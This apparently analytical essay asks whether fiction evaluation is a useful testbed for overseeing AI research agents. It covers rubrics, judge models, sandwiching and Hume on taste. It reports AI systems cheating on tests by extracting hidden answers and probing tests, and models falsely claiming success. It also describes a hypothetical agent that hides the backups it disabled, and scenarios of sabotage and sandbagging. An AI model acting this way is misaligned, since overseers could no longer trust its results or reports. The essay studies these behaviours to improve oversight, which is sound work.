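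Length is another feature that can make a report look better than it is. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated three commercial agents that search the web and write reports. People wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 requests, and language models judged whether each report met them. For two of the agents, longer reports tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. Longer reports may contain more of the required information, or the judges may have been more lenient with them. Separating the two explanations would require reports that differ in length but contain the same information. Because the judges were language models, the result doesn't show how untrained people judge research.

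### Rubrics before and after optimization

Researchers now widely use rubrics to grade reports written by research agents. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists one benchmark with 9,430 pass-or-fail criteria drawn from investigative articles.

Judge models apply such criteria fairly well. A common measure is F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. On criteria that human experts had already graded, Starace and colleagues' judge reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. In Sharma and colleagues' study, agreement with human graders was 0.72 to 0.76 when a criterion could only be met or unmet, but 0.53 to 0.57 when partial credit was possible.

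How well grading by criteria works depends on what each criterion covers. *Autorubric* (2026) had two judge models grade research reports on the same 931 criteria. The judges disagreed on 28 per cent of the criteria that involved critical analysis, but on only 14 to 15 per cent of those about listing items or going into depth. The best system had a clear lead over the second with one judge, but with the other its lead could have been due to chance. Criteria for fiction divide in a similar way, into questions of fact and questions of quality.

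The wording of the criteria also matters. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand the human-written criteria, agreement with human graders on one agent's reports dropped from 0.76 to 0.56. They suspect that the additions changed the meaning and emphasis. Fiction experiments that use model-written rubrics could have the same problem, although Zhao and colleagues' improved stories show that such rubrics can work.

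All these figures describe judges that nobody was using to train a model. Starace and colleagues hid the criteria from the agents so that they couldn't tailor their work to the test. This protects a single attempt but is less effective during training, because a model can learn a judge's weaknesses from the scores without seeing the rubric. Rajendhran and colleagues' story model became showier this way.

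The nearest equivalent in agent work involves automatic tests. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported on its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A time horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

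| How METR counted detected cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimate grows more than twentyfold depending on the scoring rule, and METR considers none of the three robust. Leaving out the cheating isn't a safe compromise, since it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even the lowest estimate could be too high if some cheating went undetected. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR writes that this didn't change its conclusions.)

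METR's result supports the lesson that a measure can fail once a model optimizes against it, but METR's setup differed from the story experiments because it used tests instead of rubrics and did not train the model on them. Cheating can also be harder to spot than purple prose, which a reader can see on the page. A cheating agent's result may look exactly like a success, so an evaluator has to inspect how the agent obtained it.

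Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, although their agents knew the reviewing criteria and could request reviews repeatedly. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But they also answered criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until there was little left to criticize. Some of the collaborators considered the early retreat to a negative result similar to exploiting the reward. A novelist can similarly avoid contradictions by never mentioning a date.

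### Written feedback and scores

In Ye and Benton's story experiment, a judge that learned from the expert's full assessments held up much better than one that learned only from scores. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also received detailed written feedback, but they did not produce an acceptable paper in as many as fifteen rounds of revision. They corrected small points and qualified their claims but never started over with a new approach, even though they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

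This doesn't contradict the result for stories, because Ye and Benton used the feedback to train a judge, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents only read it and revised a draft. Their experiment also had no group that received scores alone, so the written comments may have helped more than a bare "reject" would have.

Some feedback was also misleading. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this verdict too much weight, although their other reviewers were far more critical. An agent that can choose which criticism to believe needs a way to tell which reviewers are reliable.

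Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews could provide a training signal for research agents, since the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft that the human experts later rejected. They add that they can't tell whether it recognized quality, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Testing the reviewer on good papers as well would show whether it can tell them from bad ones. A test of fiction critiques should likewise include stories without serious faults.

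### From excerpts to whole works

Most of the fiction experiments used texts under 1,000 words. A 90,000-word novel is at least 200 times as long as the passages that trained writers and lay readers compared. We would need to know whether findings from excerpts apply to novels before applying them to research projects that take months.

A simple model shows how much an excerpt could miss. Suppose that a share *s* of the differences in quality between novels is visible in an excerpt, and the rest depends on plot, pacing and the ending. If the two parts are independent and follow bell curves, a perfect judge of excerpts would put two random novels in the right order with probability

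½ + arcsin(√s) / π.

The limit is 75 per cent when *s* is one half and 67 per cent when *s* is one quarter. More readers or a better judge model wouldn't raise these limits, because the excerpt lacks the information they would need. Nobody seems to have measured *s*. The Dutch taste test is somewhat encouraging, but it included only eight novels.

Training on short texts could also teach habits that don't work in long ones. For example, a model might learn to avoid unkept promises to the reader in 200-word stories by never hinting at anything. It would do well at that length but would not have learned to introduce a detail in chapter 3 that matters in chapter 30.

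In agent work, one ranking reversed over time. Starace and colleagues compared o1 with people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. The model led in the early hours but made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. On three papers, the people's best attempts scored 41 per cent after 48 hours, compared with 27 per cent for o1. An evaluator who stopped after six hours would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Newer agents can work productively for longer, but people might still overtake them later, so a short test could still mislead.

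Some of the research evidence comes from short texts. Kirgis and colleagues' agents worked for six days, but the graders received papers of about ten pages, much closer to the length of a short story than a novel. To measure the effect of length directly, researchers could have people judge the same novels from a page, a chapter and the whole book, and judge the same agent's work from its summary, its report and its complete log.

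### How well the lessons match

| Lesson | Evidence in fiction | Evidence in research or agent work | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local checks miss global faults | Consistency checkers find contradictions but can't tell whether a book is dull | Agents' experiments ran correctly but didn't support the conclusion; grades for code alone correlated only 0.48 with full replication grades | Fairly strong, though based on few papers |
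| Untrained evaluators reward fluency | Lay readers favoured prompted AI prose that trained writers rejected | Judge models gave longer reports higher scores, for unclear reasons; no comparison of lay and expert readers | Untested |
| Rubrics help until a model exploits them | Stories improved under a rubric but became overwritten | Judges applied research criteria fairly well; an agent cheated on automatic tests | Moderate, because the cheating involved tests and not rubrics |
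| Written feedback teaches more than scores | A judge trained on full assessments held up better than one trained on scores | Agents given detailed reviews mostly added caveats; no group received scores alone | Weak |
| Evaluators recognize faults more reliably than merits | Two quotations can prove a contradiction, but nothing comparable proves quality | Committees rarely chose the same outstanding papers, and review scores predicted citations only among rejected papers | Moderate |

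## Creative quality without ground truth: where the comparison fails

Nobody has ground truth for novels or for arguments about the risks of AI, but the reasons may differ. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, a post announcing a collection of philosophical and strategic arguments, is about questions for which people "don't have (access to) ground truth". The words in brackets distinguish questions that have no answer from those with an answer that nobody can reach yet.

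### Three meanings of "no ground truth"

Some disagreements about creative quality have no correct answer. If one reader likes sad endings and another likes happy ones, neither is wrong, and further reading won't settle the disagreement.

In other cases, experts disagree about a question that has a factual answer. Two engineers may disagree about why a bridge collapsed, although at most one of them is correct.

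A fact may also show only late. A bank can't know today whether a borrower will repay a thirty-year loan.

These cases can overlap, since experts often disagree about a prediction because the outcome hasn't arrived.

| Work to be judged | Is there a fact? | Do experts dispute it? | When does it show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | Yes, each step follows or it doesn't | Rarely for long | Once someone has checked every step |
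| An experimental result | Yes | Often, about what it means | When others repeat the experiment |
| An agent's deployed code | Yes, about whether it works | Sometimes, about its design | Partly in tests, partly after months of use |
| A conceptual argument about AI risk | Yes for a prediction, perhaps not for a value judgment | Persistently | Perhaps only once the system is in use |
| A novel's worth | Philosophers disagree | Yes | After generations, if ever |

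What a supervisor can do depends on which case applies. When a fact becomes known only later, researchers can practise on old cases. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests using completed research that is too recent to be in a model's training data. When experts dispute a fact, new evidence may prove them wrong. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and they abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. If there is no fact, neither old cases nor new evidence can help, and the supervisor can only decide whose approval to aim for.

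### Hume's standard of taste

David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) starts from two common beliefs that seem to conflict. The first is that feelings can't be mistaken, so a thousand people can have different feelings about a poem and all be right, while at most one of a thousand different opinions about a matter of fact is true. The second is that some writers really are better than others, so calling the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton would seem as foolish as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. Hume observes that people treat all tastes as equal only when the works are nearly equal, which fits the finding that readers agree least about stories of similar quality.

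Hume argues that some qualities in a work naturally tend to please, and that some people are better at noticing them. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from the same barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

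The key proves that the men had noticed something real, but it doesn't prove that the wine was worse for it. Experiments with planted errors have the same limit. They can show who noticed that a character's age changed, but not how much the change matters to the novel.

Hume says a qualified critic needs good sense, delicacy of perception, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. He calls the joint verdict of such critics "the true standard of taste and beauty". He also appeals to the test of time. Fashion or authority can make a bad poet popular for a while, but Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and still pleased them in 18th-century Paris.

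The requirement of practice bears on the finding that ordinary readers often prefer AI poems to famous human ones. *Technologies of Literature*, an essay by literary scholars, dismisses that result as trivial because the participants didn't read much poetry and preferred verse that was easy to understand. Researchers could also test Hume's claim that florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon palls, by checking whether readers like such poems less when they return to them.

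The usual objection to Hume's standard is that it is circular, because it defines good critics as those who admire good books and good books as those that good critics admire. Hume replies that whether someone is practised and unprejudiced is a question of fact, which people can investigate without first agreeing on which books are good. The test of time also supplies examples of good work without relying on today's critics.

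A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that even if the standard isn't circular, it still defines quality by consensus. The test of time only extends that consensus over more generations, and a book's survival also depends on what schools teach and publishers reprint. Physicists could all be wrong about the aether because light behaves as it does whatever they think, but if every qualified critic in every age admired a bad novel, it is hard to say what their mistake would be. Hume might accept this, since he compares beauty to colour, which we define by how things look in daylight to a healthy eye. But that is a reading of one late essay, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* warns that studying it alone misrepresents how closely his views on art are tied to his wider philosophy.

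Hume also concedes that some differences in taste are blameless and that no standard can settle them. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and one person likes concise prose while another likes ornament. On his account, a disagreement about a novel may be one reader's mistake or may have no right answer, and an experimenter often can't tell which.

### When matching the experts counts as success

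A sandwiching experiment counts as a success when non-experts reach the experts' verdict. For a computer program, that verdict is evidence of whether the program works. But non-experts who reach the experts' verdict on a piece of fiction may only have learned to conform to one group's taste.

Suppose a critique raises lay readers' agreement with creative-writing graduates from 50 to 65 per cent of pairs, but lowers their agreement with editors of thrillers from 65 to 50. Whether the method succeeded depends on which panel the researchers hired. If two panels of programmers disagreed about whether a function adds up a bill correctly, they could run it to find out, but no similar test can settle a dispute between the graduates and the editors. Likewise, when trained writers rejected prompted AI prose but accepted prose from fine-tuned models, no outside measure could establish how much the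 writing had improved.

A sandwiching experiment on fiction also counts any disagreement with the experts as an error, even when a lay reader has seen something they missed. In research, a later result can show that the dissenter was right. This matters because scalable oversight is ultimately meant for work that today's experts can't judge well.

The experiment still measures something real if researchers claim only to test whether an assistant helps people predict a particular panel's choices. Those choices are facts, so the predictions can be checked against them. Researchers would learn whether assistance can convey the panel's standard, regardless of whether that standard is a good one.

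*Automated alignment is harder than you think* classifies writing as a task that lacks clear criteria but is easy to supervise. It calls a task hard to supervise when human judgment about it is systematically flawed, and predicts that this will be true of much alignment research. But judgment can be flawed only where it can be mistaken. If a novel's worth is just the pleasure it gives each reader, readers can't be systematically wrong about it, however much they disagree. Hume thought they could be, through prejudice or lack of practice. If he was right, fiction is a more useful test of supervision.

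### What the reader can't see

A novel's reader can see the whole work, though recognizing some faults, such as a stolen plot, requires knowing other books. An agent's report, however, may omit some of what the agent did. If a company tells an agent to speed up its website, the agent might report the faster loading times without mentioning that it switched off the backups, and the damage might not appear until a disk fails.

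In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can judge a physics textbook by working through its claims or by looking into the authors' reputation and the peer review. Most evaluation combines the two. For example, a code review may catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss bugs hidden on purpose, so the reviewer also relies on evidence that the employee is honest.

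A novel's quality does not depend on whether its author tells the truth about how she wrote it, so readers can ignore the process. Experiments on fiction therefore give supervisors practice at checking outputs but very little at checking how a system behaved.

An experimenter could give the evaluator only the writing model's summary of its novel. The evaluator would have to ask what the summary leaves out, and the experimenter could look up the answer in the novel. With an agent, the complete record may be too long to read or may not exist.

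### The cost of a mistake

An overseer who approves a bad novel wastes a few hours of some readers' time. Carlsmith makes a similar contrast within AI development. A developer can start again if a flawed evaluation ruins a training run, but there may be no second attempt if the evaluation leaves a critical flaw in a safety case, which is the argument that a system is safe to use.

The acceptable error rate differs accordingly. Suppose an agent attempts 100 disastrous actions over its deployment, and the developer wants at most a 1 per cent chance that any of them gets past the overseer. The overseer can then miss no more than about one such action in 10,000.

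Novels are a slow way to demonstrate such a low miss rate. If an overseer catches the planted fault in each of *n* independent trials, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. A hundred novels without a miss would rule out only rates above 3 per cent. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 novels, or 90 working years of reading at six hours per novel. With 1,000-word stories it would take one working year, but the result would apply only to the kinds of fault planted in the stories.

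Unlike a verdict on a novel, a safety verdict also has to combine many pieces of evidence. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how the model works, and that assumption has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5 per cent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes such shared errors as a central danger, because the overall assessment can be badly wrong even when every paper states its own uncertainty correctly. Existing oversight methods don't handle shared errors well, and judging novels one at a time gives researchers no practice at dealing with them.

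### Reasons to conceal

Fiction writers have little reason to hide facts from the person judging the book, except temporarily, as when a crime writer withholds the murderer's name until the end. A model in training may learn to write ornate nonsense if its judge rewards it, but the nonsense is in the text, where anyone can read it.

An agent rewarded for finishing tasks has a reason to hide that it didn't finish. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites developers' own 2026 tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. The models could have done this without a long-term plan. Carlsmith also considers AI systems with long-term plans that sabotage research to gain power, or that hold back good research they could do.

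A model that deliberately holds back on other work has a fairly close equivalent in fiction, because a reader can't see the better novel that a model chose not to write. Researchers could also give a writing model a motive to hide contradictions by rewarding it for each one the evaluator misses. In a similar exercise proposed for research, one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team looks for them with AI help. In the fiction version, the hidden contradictions would all be in the text, so the exercise wouldn't prepare anyone for an agent that conceals its actions.

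### Does conceptual research have a fact that fiction lacks?

Defenders of the comparison can reply that the lack of ground truth is an advantage. Mathematics and code are easier to supervise partly because someone can check the result. Some of the most important safety research can't be checked this way, and an oversight method that works on fiction has at least worked without such a check.

Carlsmith's account of research gives this reply some support. He divides fields by how people evaluate the work. In some, they check whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, experiments and mathematics constrain the answer. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, people can only think about the work and argue. Relativity was a great conceptual advance but doesn't belong in this last group, because experiments and mathematics could test it. Carlsmith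 considers the human record of judging conceptual research fairly weak, with disagreements that last for generations. He asks who decides which human researchers are best if developers want AI to match them, and anyone choosing a panel of literary experts faces the same question.

Hume thought judgments of poetry were more stable than judgments of philosophy, because philosophical systems replaced one another while Terence and Virgil kept their admirers. But lasting admiration isn't the same as truth, and a theory may lose its followers because someone has found it to be false.

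The reply doesn't account for a distinction that Carlsmith draws in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. Whether a new AI system will turn against its developers has an objective answer, even if it arrives too late to help. Researchers can therefore practise on related questions whose answers come sooner, such as short-term forecasts or safety cases for less dangerous systems. Ethical questions never get such feedback, and they may have no objective answer. In Carlsmith's example, people may never discover a fact that settles whether an emotional but truthful appeal was manipulative.

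The reply therefore holds for some conceptual research but fails for much of the rest. Fiction is a reasonable model for questions like the one about manipulation, where supervisors must decide whose considered judgment to follow. It is a poor model for predictions about whether a system is safe, because the whole panel can agree on such a prediction and be wrong, and an experiment on fiction cannot detect that kind of failure.

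Carlsmith's argument gives some support for using fiction as a testbed. To automate research at the level of the best people, developers need to know which work is as good as the best human work, not which conclusions are true. Philosophers often agree that an argument is strong while disputing its conclusion, much as critics may respect a novel they dislike. Carlsmith still finds the amount of disagreement worrying, and a strong argument for a false conclusion about safety is still dangerous.

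Researchers have begun to measure judgments of arguments directly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts on topics such as decision theory and AI risk. According to *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), raters assess, among other things, whether an argument attacks a central point, how well the attack succeeds and whether its claims are correct. This method doesn't require knowing which conclusions are true.

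A single researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so the problem of conforming to one taste remains. Some arguments also have ratings from other people, and Cooper and colleagues report that people agreed with one another more than with the models. They expect even an ideal judge to score only about 85 out of 100 because the ratings are noisy.

Another part of the index tests consistency, which can be checked without an expert verdict. If a model gives a 30 per cent chance that a safety measure will fail and a 40 per cent chance that it will fail without anyone noticing, at least one figure is wrong. A reader who prefers novel A to B, B to C, and C to A is inconsistent in a similar way. But consistent probabilities can still be far from the truth, whereas there may be no fact that could show a consistent ranking of novels to be wrong.

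One result on arguments resembles the findings on fiction. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an untrained judge model gave near-perfect scores to 29 per cent of the AI-written arguments that the human expert considered almost worthless, compared with 10 per cent of equally weak human-written ones. After training on expert ratings, it gave none of them such scores. The untrained judge may have scored fluency rather than quality. Selection may also have contributed, because the researchers used judge models to choose the AI-written arguments, which favoured weak ones that such models overrate.

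These arguments are short, so they don't replace novels for studying evaluators who lack time. Book-length forecasts could combine the useful features of both, because they take hours to read, experts disagree about them when they appear, and later events settle many of their claims. It would be hard to find enough forecasts whose outcomes neither the readers nor the models already know.
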